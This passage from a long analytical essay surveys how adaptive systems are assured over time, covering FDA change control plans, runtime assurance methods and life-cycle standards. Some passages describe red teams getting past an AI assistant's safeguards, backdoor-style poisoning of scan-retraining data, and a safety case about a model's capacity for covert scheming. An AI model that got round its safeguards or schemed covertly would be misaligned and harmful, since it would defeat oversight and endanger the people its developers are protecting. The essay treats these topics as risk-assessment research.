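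A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, how often it expects to make them, and whether people or software will install them. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update, including the criteria the new version must meet. The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

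FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a group of patients within the population that FDA originally approved. The device must keep its intended use. FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but regards these as more complex and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on them.

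One of FDA's invented examples is intensive care software that analyses heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to raise fewer false alarms while still catching nearly as many real emergencies. FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original software catches 90 per cent of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 3 percentage points. The manufacturer then has to show statistically that the new version catches more than 87 per cent and gives significantly fewer false alarms. If it succeeds, it can update the labelling, tell users and release the new version. Otherwise, it must record the failure and leave the old version in place.

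In a second scenario, the retrained software can predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this, but its plan includes no method for testing predictions, so the new claim needs a new application. FDA is equally strict about method. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are correct, so it also needs a new application. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which FDA can seize.

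### A real update

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to the Fibresolve software made under an authorised plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version when those details are missing. Some of the study's authors work for the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

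They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required them to show that the new version was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old one. The new version detected 44.6 per cent of cases and the old one 41.0 per cent, a difference of 3.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1). The update passed because the bottom of that interval is well above −10. The new version also correctly cleared slightly more of the patients without the disease.

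This is good evidence that the update did no serious harm, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The update could also pass the test without fixing weaknesses that both versions shared. Among patients whose lung capacity was still well preserved, each version detected only 11.8 per cent of cases.

A margin like this could let small losses add up over several updates. If each version only had to come within 10 points of the one before, detection could fall from 60 per cent to 55, then 50, then 45, without any single update failing. FDA therefore asks manufacturers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the one before it. The third update would then fail, because it is 15 points below the original.

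### How many devices have a plan

Most AI devices do not have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Eglovitch reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent. However, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 alone, or 16.7 per cent, 15 of them in radiology.

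These figures are hard to reconcile with each other or with a third count. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, which covers devices up to April 2026, identifies 34 radiology AI devices with plans. FDA cleared 22 of these in 2025, which leaves 12 for all other years. That is fewer than the other study's count of 15 for 2024. Poor records may be part of the reason, since FDA's database did not match its summaries of individual devices for 9 of the 34.

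The public summaries also omit much of what an outsider would need to judge a plan. Dabek and colleagues found all four elements they looked for in 72 per cent of cases. The radiology review found no summary that described continuous monitoring of performance or specified how large a decline would trigger retraining. Hospitals cannot check whether the confidential plans contain these details.

A manufacturer that wants to change the plan itself generally has to apply to FDA again and submit the revised plan. FDA expects that most of these revisions could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It intends to focus its review on whatever has changed most, which will mainly be the plan if the device is much the same. A shorter type of application may be enough when well-established methods exist for evaluating the revision. In the meantime, the manufacturer can keep making changes that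 the old plan covers.

### The European rule

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. When a provider substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, the system must go through a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that changes are exempt if the provider defined them during the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation.

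The Act does not specify how precisely the provider has to define those changes. A provider might write only "periodic retraining on new patient data", which would give an assessor much less to examine than the list of data sources, tests and pass marks that FDA recommends. EU medical device law also has no direct equivalent of the Act's "substantial modification", so a change to a medical device that one law exempts from review might still need review under the other.

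The rule is largely untested, because the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026).

### Attacks that are not on the list

Advance approval works well when developers can list the changes they will need. A manufacturer can expect new scanners, more patient data and colder water further north, but an attacker will look for something the manufacturer did not expect. The FDA also recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes and the tests they must pass. These summaries help doctors, but they could show an attacker which problems the manufacturer can fix quickly.

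Type I adaptation offers some protection. An attacker who sends false readings to the heater's managing system can only make it choose another of the ten safe settings. With Type II, false readings of the inflow could make it install option 9 when the water is warm and slow, which might cause scalding. But even Type I's protection depends on actual conditions matching those that the developers simulated. If the attacker falsifies readings from the thermometer that the controller itself uses, all ten settings may overheat the water, and switching between them will not help.

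Suppose an attacker finds a way to alter lung scans so that a diagnostic model misses signs of disease. The manufacturer might not need a new application to fix the network flaw that let the attacker in, because FDA requires one only for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But retraining the model to resist altered scans might also change its accuracy on ordinary ones. If the plan does not cover such retraining, the manufacturer probably has to apply to FDA while the attack continues to work.

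The tests in a plan can miss attacks too. Fibresolve's test cases came from scans collected between 2005 and 2018, so they cannot include an attack invented in 2027. An attacker might also slip doctored scans into the retraining data, so that the new model goes wrong only when a scan carries a particular mark. Such a model could match the old one on clean test scans and pass.

### Approving a method of response

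Supporters of advance approval can reply that a plan may cover a method of responding to attacks without listing each response. FDA's plans already do this to some extent. FDA approves the data, training procedure and pass mark, and the manufacturer can then release a model that FDA has never examined. A plan for attacks could require the manufacturer to collect examples of a new attack, retrain on half of them, and test on both the other half and the original cases. *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* also recommends releasing updates in stages where appropriate, with rules set in advance for stopping or reversing them.

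In *User-Guided Evolution*, Dong, Tinnes and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea on an email program. Users ask for changes in ordinary language, and an AI agent makes them by rewriting the program's code. The program's owner decides beforehand which parts of the code may change, which operations are forbidden and which checks a new version must pass, rather than approving each change. The agent works on a separate copy and cannot alter the component that enforces these rules.

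Of 28 requests, the system correctly refused 5 that were hostile and 10 that were infeasible. It implemented 12 of the other 13, in a median time of 7 minutes, and 10 of those 12 worked as the user had asked. The speed is encouraging for anyone who has to respond to an attack. The evidence for security is much weaker. Even if the 5 hostile requests had been a random sample, a system that let through 45 per cent of such requests would still have about a 5 per cent chance of refusing all five. Real attackers would also keep trying until something worked. Dong and colleagues expect that safety-critical systems, including medical devices, may have to restrict such changes.

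Reversing a bad update also helps less against an attacker than against an ordinary fault. If a retrained model performs badly on a new scanner, the hospital can return to the previous version while the manufacturer investigates. But if the manufacturer retrained the model because of an attack, the attacker already knows how to defeat the previous version.

A more general method of response covers more attacks, but the approver learns less from it about what the manufacturer will install. FDA accepts that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. Even so, a plan written for altered scans might be useless if the next attacker tampers with patients' recorded lung capacity, and the manufacturer would then have to ask FDA to approve a new plan during the attack.

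## The view that assurance should be produced while the system runs

On this view, developers complete only part of the assurance case before deployment. They leave gaps for claims that depend on conditions in service, and the running system fills them by checking proposed changes and recording the results as evidence. A manufacturer under attack would then not have to wait for a new approval before changing its system.

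### Moving part of certification to run time

The computer scientist John Rushby argued in papers published from 2007 to 2009 that assurance should be produced while the system runs. His starting point was that engineers were already settling parts of a design after certification. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) gives the example of aircraft computers whose configuration data can run to 50,000 lines. The data determine how programs share memory and processor time, so one mistake could disrupt many functions at once. Testing is difficult because there are many possible configurations, and an individual system may configure itself only once.

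Rushby proposed checking the configuration automatically once it is known, so that the checker could ignore all the others. He applied the same reasoning to systems that keep changing as they run. Before deployment, engineers have to allow for every state the system might ever reach, but a checker inside the running system needs to consider only the states the system can reach from its present one, and perhaps only for a short time ahead. He therefore thought a check at run time could be more credible than the same check at design time.

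Only automated calculations can move to runtime. People still have to decide how much risk of scalding is acceptable, and engineers still have to analyse the models that the calculations will use. In his 2008 paper, Rushby presented runtime methods as an addition to conventional ones. Conventional methods had made accidents rare in the conditions designers anticipated, and he wanted runtime evidence for unanticipated ones.

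### Monitoring the assumptions

To find out what the running system should check, Rushby suggests writing the steps of an assurance case as theorems:

$$A_1, \ldots, A_n, S \vdash R$$

Here *S* is the system, *R* is the requirement, and *A*<sub>1</sub> to *A*<sub>n</sub> are assumptions. The symbol ⊢ means that *R* follows by proof from everything on its left. For a water heater, *S* could be the controller with a particular set of gains, and *R* the 90 °C limit on the outflow. The assumptions might be:

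- *A*<sub>1</sub>: water enters at 25 °C or below.
- *A*<sub>2</sub>: water flows at 2 litres a minute or faster.
- *A*<sub>3</sub>: the thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C.

If the flow drops to 1 litre a minute, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to this heater. The water may still stay at a safe temperature, for instance if the heating element is off. Rushby therefore treats a violated assumption as an early warning, and the response could range from logging it to starting a repair. The warning may come while the water is still cool, whereas a safety monitor that measures only the outflow cannot detect the problem until the water is hot.

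Runtime verification makes such monitors easier to build. Engineers state a property formally, and a tool generates a program that checks the running system against it. *A*<sub>2</sub> is easy to monitor because this takes only a flow meter. *A*<sub>3</sub> is harder because the heater needs a second thermometer to check the first, and if the two disagree, their readings don't show which is wrong.

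The assumption that failed on the Boeing 777 near Perth, that at most one accelerometer was faulty, was of this harder kind. A monitor could have checked it only by identifying the faulty accelerometers, and a faulty sensor can keep producing believable readings. Rushby remarks that fault tolerance would be easy if it were always feasible to detect faulty components.

His fallback is anomaly detection, which checks whether software is behaving as it usually does. Security researchers developed the method to catch intruders and later adapted it to viruses. One version records which operations follow which. Suppose that during testing, a heater's program always read the thermometer between power adjustments. If it later adjusts the power twice in a row, the monitor raises an alarm, even though nobody had listed this as a fault.

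When the threat is a virus, analysts can derive a model of normal behaviour from the program's original code, because the virus alters the program. This does not work for a violated assumption, which leaves the code unchanged, so the model would include the faulty behaviour as normal. Rushby therefore recommends building the model from behaviour recorded during thorough testing, when engineers would have noticed and fixed such faults.

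An alarm may mean only that the system has met a situation nobody tested. An automatic response can then do harm, as on American Airlines flight 903, where the display software treated a real roll rate as a fault. Anomaly detection is also weaker against an attacker who has studied the system's normal behaviour and can stay within it.

### A heater that designs its own controllers

Diemert and Weber illustrate Type III adaptations, whose options developers cannot list in advance, with a heater controlled by a neural network. The network sets the heating power from current and past readings of the inflow, the outflow and the outside temperature. The managing system can change both the network's weights and its structure, so there are far too many possible networks to test before the heater leaves the factory.

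The managing system tests each candidate network in simulations designed to provoke dangerous behaviour. If the network passes, the managing system installs it, adds the results to the safety case and restarts the safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case, with a threshold that shows when the claim is in doubt. One indicator for the heater is the time the outflow spends above 85.5 °C, which is 95 per cent of the 90 °C limit. If that time exceeds 60 seconds in an hour, the managing system resets the controller's configuration.

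The developers have to argue five points before deployment:

- The managing system installs new networks safely.
- The evidence available at design time, such as simulations of how the heater might adapt, shows that the adaptation is reasonably safe.
- The simulation suite is a suitable way to judge a new network, despite its limits.
- The managing system will not install a network that it has judged unsafe.
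- It detects changes in the indicators and responds to them.

During operation, the managing system has to support two further claims. It uses the simulation results as evidence that the network it has chosen is safe, and the indicators as evidence that the heater remains safe.

The third point is the hardest to establish. Suppose the suite contains 300 scenarios drawn at random from the conditions the heater will meet. A network that overheats the water in 1 per cent of those conditions would pass all 300 with a probability of

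$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

This is fairly reassuring for a single network, but the managing system can keep generating networks until one passes. If it tried 50 networks that were all this bad but had unrelated weaknesses, the probability that at least one would pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

The developers could reduce this risk by having the managing system retest the winning network on fresh scenarios. They would have to design that step before deployment, because a safety case that contained only the winner's perfect score would leave out the 49 failures.

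### Perpetual assurances

Weyns and colleagues describe more generally what a system needs if it is to keep producing evidence. They use the term "perpetual assurances" for a lifelong process in which people and the system together supply new evidence that the system meets its requirements. Their fifteen sources of uncertainty fall into four groups:

| Group | Sources of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| The system | Simplified models; models that become outdated as the system adapts; missing parts; unknown future values; the adaptation functions themselves; machine learning; subsystems that adapt separately |
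| Its goals | Finding out what people need; stating it precisely; future changes of goal |
| Its surroundings | Conditions that sensors cannot fully determine; noisy readings; differing sources of information |
| People | Mistakes by users and administrators; components that belong to someone else |

Some of this uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce, as when a heater learns how cold its water supply usually is. Some is inherent variation, and no amount of data will let the heater predict exactly when someone will next turn on a tap.

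Weyns and colleagues then set ten requirements. Three require the process to continually observe the sources of uncertainty, quantify the uncertainty and if possible reduce it, and deal with several sources acting together. Another three require it to keep deriving evidence, fit that evidence into the existing argument, and combine it with evidence from human experts where automation falls short. A seventh requires assurance of the tools, people and processes that do this work.

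The last three requirements concern how well the process works. It must update the argument before the system does anything the previous version did not cover. It must not interfere with the system's main job. It must also produce evidence that people can read and audit when deciding whether to use the system or investigating a failure.

### One cycle of ENTRUST

Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, built a method called ENTRUST that meets many of these requirements. They demonstrated it on a simulated underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean with three sensors. The managing system can switch each sensor on or off and change the vehicle's speed. It has four requirements to meet:

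- **R1:** take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements every 10 metres.
- **R2:** use at most 120 joules on the sensors every 10 metres.
- **R3:** among the configurations that satisfy R1 and R2, choose the one with the lowest cost, which combines energy use and slowness.
- **R4:** stop the vehicle if no suitable configuration emerges within 2 seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate.

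Before deployment, the engineers model the monitoring, analysis, planning and execution steps of the managing system. They use a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to show that the steps never block one another and that R4 always holds. The vehicle then runs these models directly, which avoids the errors that translating them into code could introduce. The engineers also write an assurance case that includes the evidence for R4 but leaves gaps for the evidence for R1 to R3, which depends on how the sensors perform at sea.

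For those gaps, the engineers supply an incomplete Markov chain model of each sensor. A Markov chain is a set of states with rates or probabilities for moving between them. Here the states represent events such as taking a measurement and finding it accurate or inaccurate. The vehicle fills in the measurement rates during the mission.

In the worked example, sensors 1, 2 and 3 start with rates of 5, 4 and 4 measurements a second. The vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres a second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on when sensor 3 slows to 1 measurement a second. Leaving out details such as the energy for switching sensors, the expected number of accurate measurements in 10 metres is roughly

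$$N \approx \frac{10}{v} \sum_i x_i\, r_i\, p_i$$

where *v* is the speed, *x*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if sensor *i* is on and 0 if it is off, *r*<sub>i</sub> is its measurement rate, and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that a measurement is accurate enough at that speed. Even if every measurement were accurate, the old configuration would now give only

$$\frac{10}{2.8} \times (4 + 1) \approx 18$$

which is below the 20 that R1 demands. The managing system responds in five steps:

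1. It records the new rate and updates the model of sensor 3.
2. It uses a probabilistic model checker called PRISM to calculate the expected measurements, energy and cost of 147 configurations, made up of 7 combinations of sensors at 21 speeds.
3. It discards the configurations that break R1 or R2 and picks the cheapest of the rest, which uses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres a second.
4. It switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off, and then changes the speed.
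5. It puts the PRISM results into the gaps in the assurance case and stores this version alongside the earlier ones.

The new configuration takes about 28 measurements every 10 metres, so it satisfies R1 if at least 71 per cent of them are accurate. Taking them uses about 77 joules, well within R2's limit.

### What the ENTRUST experiments found

Calinescu and colleagues simulated a mission of 2,100 seconds in which sensors slowed down and recovered. They also applied the method to a currency-trading system that chose between two suppliers for each of six online services. After each change, they checked whether the managing system had read the change correctly, picked the right configuration and carried out the plan, and found that it had every time.

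A vehicle that kept its starting configuration would have done much worse, collecting only 13, 15 and 7 accurate measurements every 10 metres during the three periods of sensor trouble. Keeping all three sensors on would have satisfied R1 but broken the energy limit throughout.

The team then tested vehicles with three, four, five and six sensors. They ran 30 experiments with each number of sensors, using randomly chosen energy use and cost weights. The managing system found a configuration that met the requirements whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle. On a laptop, checking all the configurations after a change took less than 1.5 seconds for the three-sensor vehicle and less than 2 seconds for the trading system. Checking the general properties of the managing system before deployment took up to 12 minutes per property.

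These results show that a machine can choose a configuration, produce evidence for the choice and complete a structured argument within seconds. They give much weaker support for basing a safety claim on such evidence. The engineers proved R4, the vehicle's only safety requirement, before deployment, and the evidence gathered at sea concerned measurements, energy and cost. Diemert and Weber also observe that the ENTRUST case studies mainly concern reliability and performance.

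Calinescu and colleagues also assumed that the vehicle's requirements were correct and that its other software worked. They judged the finished assurance cases themselves against published guidelines and had not yet submitted any to a regulator. None of the simulated changes involved an attacker.

### Dynamic safety cases in aircraft and cars

ENTRUST's completed argument is a dynamic safety case, which means that some of its claims or evidence are updated while the system is in use. Herd and Heinemann (2026) write in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the idea in 2015. Diemert and Weber describe a later version that Denney, Pai and others developed for aircraft that taxi by themselves. This version estimates how much confidence the case deserves at each moment, and the aircraft uses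 the estimate to decide whether to take a contingency action.

Herd and Heinemann show how such confidence can rise and fall. They studied software that detects traffic cones at roadworks, running in a simulated car. They divide confidence in a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* favourable observations and *s* unfavourable ones,

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \quad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \quad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

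In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. The researchers then added some uncertainty because the test data might not have been good enough.

During the drive, an indicator checks ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Suppose two of the ten frames are failures. Adding 8 successes and 2 failures to the test results would leave the success rate at about 95.6 per cent, because ten new observations are few compared with the 2,440 old ones. Herd and Heinemann wanted a quicker response, so their rule adds the new observations and then moves some belief directly to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of failure. In the simulation, confidence dropped promptly when the detector missed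 cones and recovered slowly afterwards.

The rule gives a useful alarm, but its number is no longer an ordinary estimate of how often the detector works. The rule also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although a cone hidden behind another may stay hidden for several groups. The largest obstacle to using the indicator on a road is that it requires the true number of cones. The simulator could supply that number, but a car that has missed a cone usually has no record of it.

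*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes a framework in which monitors reopen a claim when one of its assumptions fails or confidence in it falls below a threshold such as 0.95. Engineers then sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use estimates of cost and importance to decide which evidence to replace first. The example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, but the researchers have built only the part of the framework that works before deployment.

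*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* adds that a new component may need only a local check if it provides the same guarantees to the components around it. If those guarantees change, claims elsewhere in the assurance case may also fail. For telecommunications networks, Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each automated decision so that the network can withdraw the decision when an assumption fails. They found no existing mechanism that does this across different kinds of controller.

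### Proposals for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI models change them often, and the people who try to misuse those models change their methods too. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposed that companies' safety policies and safety cases inform revisions of each other. At the time, no frontier AI company had published a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also called for attention to a model's capabilities throughout its life.

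*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed proposal for responding to changing threats. It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if its safeguards failed. Before release, the developer pays a red team (people who attack the system to test it) to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered in a given time.

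A mathematical model then turns these results into an estimate of risk. It combines the time needed to get past the safeguards with estimates of how long novices would persist and how likely they would be to succeed. The developer releases the assistant only if the added risk is below a threshold. After release, the red team keeps attacking with new methods from social media and black markets, and the developer updates the estimate.

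The developer also needs time to respond, so the safety case has to look ahead. If *T* is the threshold and the developer can fix a problem within one month, the safety case requires

$$\text{risk forecast for one month ahead} < T$$

The forecast allows for the safeguards suddenly failing. Suppose the threshold is $100 million of expected damage a year and the present estimate is $40 million. If losing the safeguards today would raise the estimate to $90 million within a month, the assistant can stay in service. If the estimate would rise to $120 million in that time, the developer has to act now, for example by restricting access, even though the present risk is well below the threshold.

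This approach deals with adversaries more directly than the heater and underwater vehicle examples do, because much of its evidence comes from people trying to defeat the system. But it relies on the red team finding weaknesses no later than real attackers do. Clymer and colleagues support this by claiming that red-team members are on average more competent than individual novices and have good resources and incentives. Their example does not cover expert attackers. They also describe the one-month response time as an arbitrary placeholder, so a real developer would need evidence for its own figure.

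Lee and colleagues offer a template for AI systems that keep changing. It compares each new version's safety with the previous version's and requires dated evidence that engineers can trace back to earlier versions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* identifies a difficulty for cases that depend on what a model cannot do. In its safety case, Google DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the stealth and situational awareness it would need to cause severe harm covertly. But some of the abilities behind these also make a model more useful, so the company has commercial reasons to develop them. The reviewers want the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

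### The time available for checking

Critics can object that a running system may not have enough time to check its options properly. ENTRUST met its 2-second limit with three sensors. Six sensors can be combined in 63 ways, which at 21 speeds gives 1,323 configurations, and each model is also larger. Calinescu and colleagues report that checking time grows exponentially, and they consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

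Engineers can save time by deriving a formula like the one for *N* before the mission, so that the vehicle only has to insert the new measurement rate. Such formulas work best when the system has few possible structures, because each new structure may need its own formula. Weyns and colleagues review this shortcut and others, such as simulating a sample of possible runs to get an approximate answer, or rechecking only the components that a change affects.

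A system can also delay a change until the check is complete. A heater could keep its old neural network for a week while it simulates a new one, which is reasonable if the water supply is changing slowly but less so if an attacker has learned to defeat the old network. In that case, the system needs a safe state to wait in, and the attacker may be able to exploit that state too. For example, anyone who could make all three of the underwater vehicle's sensors appear to fail could stop the vehicle.

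### Errors in the runtime model

A calculation can be correct for the model but wrong for the real system. If sensor 3 reports 4 measurements a second but takes only 1, PRISM will calculate that the old configuration satisfies R1, and the assurance case will contain a correct calculation based on the wrong measurement rate. Similarly, the heater's managing system may select networks that do well because of errors in the simulator, and more simulations with the same errors would not reveal this.

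Defenders reply that the system can keep correcting its model from observations and can also measure results directly. The heater's indicator depends on the real outflow temperature, so it can reveal an unsafe network that passed in simulation. This helps only if the thermometer is accurate and the warning comes before the harm.

Rushby discusses a way to tolerate some false readings. Each sensor reports a range that should contain the true value, and the system looks for values that fall within enough of the ranges. With 2*f* + 1 sensors, it can tolerate up to *f* faulty ones. Suppose three thermometers report 60–62 °C, 61–63 °C and 40–42 °C. If at most one is faulty, the true temperature must lie between 61 °C and 62 °C, where two of the ranges overlap.

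An attacker who controls only one of the thermometers cannot move this result outside the range of a working thermometer, but an attacker with control of two can make them agree on a false value. Controlling two may be no harder than controlling one if all three use the same network. Rushby raises a similar danger for aircraft that share flight plans to avoid collisions, since an enemy could file a false plan. He expects security and authentication to deal with impostors, so the safety argument also depends on those measures.

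### Evidence that no person has read

A person can study one safety case carefully, but a fleet of adaptive systems could produce far too many to study this way. If 10,000 heaters each installed a new network every week, there would be 520,000 updates a year. Reading each for ten minutes would take about 87,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 50 people.

Six people each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's case, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Reviewing a revision should be quicker than reviewing a whole case, but the developer in the example by Clymer and colleagues has only one month to respond to rising risk and updates its models every 24 hours with newly discovered attacks.

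AI tools could help people keep up, but Dykstra warns that they may also select, summarise or produce the evidence. A reviewer who reads only a summary may not know what the tool left out.

Supporters can answer that people do not need to read every result if they have examined the method that produces it. Rushby asks why engineers who already trust model checkers before deployment should not trust the same techniques at run time. People can also concentrate on the most important changes. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that human operators could approve major reconfigurations, and ENTRUST keeps every version of the assurance case. Herd and Heinemann expect fleet operators to watch the indicators during operation, while regulators may prefer periodic summaries and records of how operators handled violations.

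Reading a sample of the updates would probably reveal a fault that affects many heaters, but could easily miss an attack on a single one. A machine can instead check some kinds of evidence for every update. Rushby suggests that a system could issue a certificate with each change, much as some theorem provers produce a proof that a separate program can check. This suits claims that can be proved from a model. No comparable check exists for a red team's report that it found no way past the safeguards, so someone still has to judge whether the team was skilled enough and searched long enough.

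## The view that the whole life cycle should be assured

A fixed monitor, a list of approved changes and an automatic check at run time all depend on a description of the system written before it went into service. Supporters of the life-cycle view doubt that any such description will stay accurate for twenty years. A company that starts by selling water heaters may later connect them to the internet, let an electricity supplier switch them off at peak times, and buy the controller from another firm. The engineers who designed the first heater could not have listed the hazards of the latest one, but they could have described how the company would notice such changes, who would have to agree on a response, and what evidence a new version would need.

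In the TIGARS report on self-driving vehicles, Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to justify the claim that a deployed system "will continue to perform as required in future". They treat this as a claim about the system's life cycle, which is everything people do with the system from the first plans to its retirement. They do so because nobody fully controls or understands such a vehicle. It may learn from experience, suppliers may update its components without the developers knowing the effects, and it will meet other systems that did not exist when it was designed. They conclude that some failures are inevitable, so developers should prepare to respond to them and learn from them.

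### From DEOS to an international standard

This view comes from DEOS, a Japanese project supervised by Mario Tokoro, the founder of Sony Computer Science Laboratories. Its name originally stood for Dependable Embedded Operating System. The project calls a system closed if its boundary, functions and structure are fixed, and open if they change over time. According to the project's *Background and Objectives of DEOS*, earlier research had concentrated on accidental and deliberate faults. DEOS instead concentrated on failures that happen because people's knowledge of a system is incomplete and its future is uncertain.

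The DEOS Project's *Concept of DEOS* describes three products of this work. The first is the process that links the change accommodation and failure response cycles. The second is a set of software tools to support that process, including a runtime environment that monitors the system and reacts when it fails. The third is the D-Case, an assurance case that also records what the people concerned agreed on and how they reached agreement.

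In 2013 The Open Group, an industry standards body, published a standard called Dependability through Assuredness, which Sony CSL says was based on a contribution from DEOS. Help Net Security's *Dependability through Assuredness Standard released* says it is meant for complex systems whose objectives, regulations and business partners change, especially where it is unclear who owns or operates what. A draft of an international standard followed in 2014, and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the final version, IEC 62853, in June 2018.

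The standard expands the DEOS definition by adding that different people recognise and describe an open system differently. Also according to the standard, every substantial system has both open and conventional aspects. For example, engineers could treat a heater's tank and heating element as closed but its internet service as open, because other companies can change that service without asking the engineers.

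### What the standard requires

IEC 62853 groups the work of a life cycle into four process views. A process view collects all the activities that relate to one concern, whichever department does them and whenever they happen.

| Process view | What it has to achieve | Example for a heater |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus building | The people concerned share an understanding of the system and make explicit agreements about it | The manufacturer and its customers agree on a maximum water temperature |
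| Accountability achievement | Everyone knows in advance what will follow if someone breaks an agreement, including any remedies | The manufacturer will explain any scalding and compensate the victim |
| Failure response | The service continues as far as possible, with the least damage, and the failure does not recur | Staff limit the heater's power while they look for the fault |
| Change accommodation | The system stays fit for purpose as its purpose, objectives, environment or performance changes | The manufacturer lowers the maximum temperature for a new kind of customer |

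The standard reserves the term "change accommodation" for changes that require the people concerned to renew their agreement. A heater that retunes itself within limits everyone has accepted is operating normally, but changing those limits is change accommodation. The activity has to bring the system back into line with its purpose, update the agreements to match, and use lessons from failures to improve dependability. IEC regards every agreement as a "provisional snapshot" that will need updating.

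An annex to the standard has a template for the assurance case. The overall argument has one branch for each process view, used to show that the life cycle achieves that view's required outcomes. In the failure response branch, for example, a company claims that it has prepared its responses, carries them out when necessary, accounts for them to the people affected, and improves the life cycle afterwards. Engineers divide these claims further until they can support each one with evidence.

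DEOS engineers drew up a similar argument for their own process. The argument's change branch relies on monitoring the system's purpose and environment for changes, with one manual for handling them and another for explaining them. The failure branch separates failures the engineers designed for, failures they foresaw but left out of the design, and failures they did not foresee. For unforeseen failures, the evidence is a general response manual and a record that the engineers know such failures can happen. This shows that the company has thought about unforeseen failures, but it is weak evidence that the manual would work.

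The standard's more practical suggestion for surprises is to identify the system's key functions, work out what would happen if each one were lost, and arrange a backup or a quick recovery. Engineers can do this even for causes they have not thought of and so cannot prevent. For example, a hospital can install a generator without predicting every possible cause of a power cut. This approach works less well when an attacker leaves a function running but corrupts its results, because the backup may never start.

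### How a change moves through the life cycle

*総合信頼性ライフサイクルモデルOSD-LCMの概要* (Kinoshita, Takeyama and Morita, 2022), an overview of a life cycle model for dependability, follows a change from its discovery to the release of a new version. Each version of the system has a file containing its agreements, specifications, test reports and operating data, along with their history. The file passes through a series of stages, and a named person decides when it may enter or leave each one.

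Suppose a manufacturer sells heaters to factories, which have agreed to a maximum water temperature of 90 °C. Then nurseries start buying the heaters too.

1. **Operation:** the heaters run, and the manufacturer records data about them and their surroundings.
2. **Change detection:** sales records reveal the new customers. The heaters all keep to the agreed limit, so the manufacturer classes this as a change and not as a failure. It leaves the current version in service, copies its file, and adds a report of the change to the copy.
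3. **Consensus:** the manufacturer, the nurseries and a regulator discuss whether the heater needs to change. They agree on a limit of 45 °C for nurseries and add a change request to the file.
4. **Development:** engineers build and test the new version. The manufacturer also decides who will answer questions and deal with complaints about it.
5. **Accountability:** the manufacturer explains the new version and these arrangements to the people affected.
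6. **Return to operation:** the new version enters service, and the manufacturer merges its file with the old one.

Copying the file lets the old version keep working in the meantime. This suits the factories, but a nursery heater might scald a child while the parties negotiate. The manufacturer would act faster if it classed the situation as a failure. In this model, a failure is a departure from what people agreed, so the classification depends on how they worded the agreement. If they had agreed that the water would not scald users, rather than on 90 °C, the nursery heaters would have been failing from their first day.

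Kinoshita and colleagues give an example of a change that involves no failure. Once most users have moved to 5G, a phone app designed for 4G networks may still do everything its makers promised but no longer be of much use to those users.

### The failure cycle

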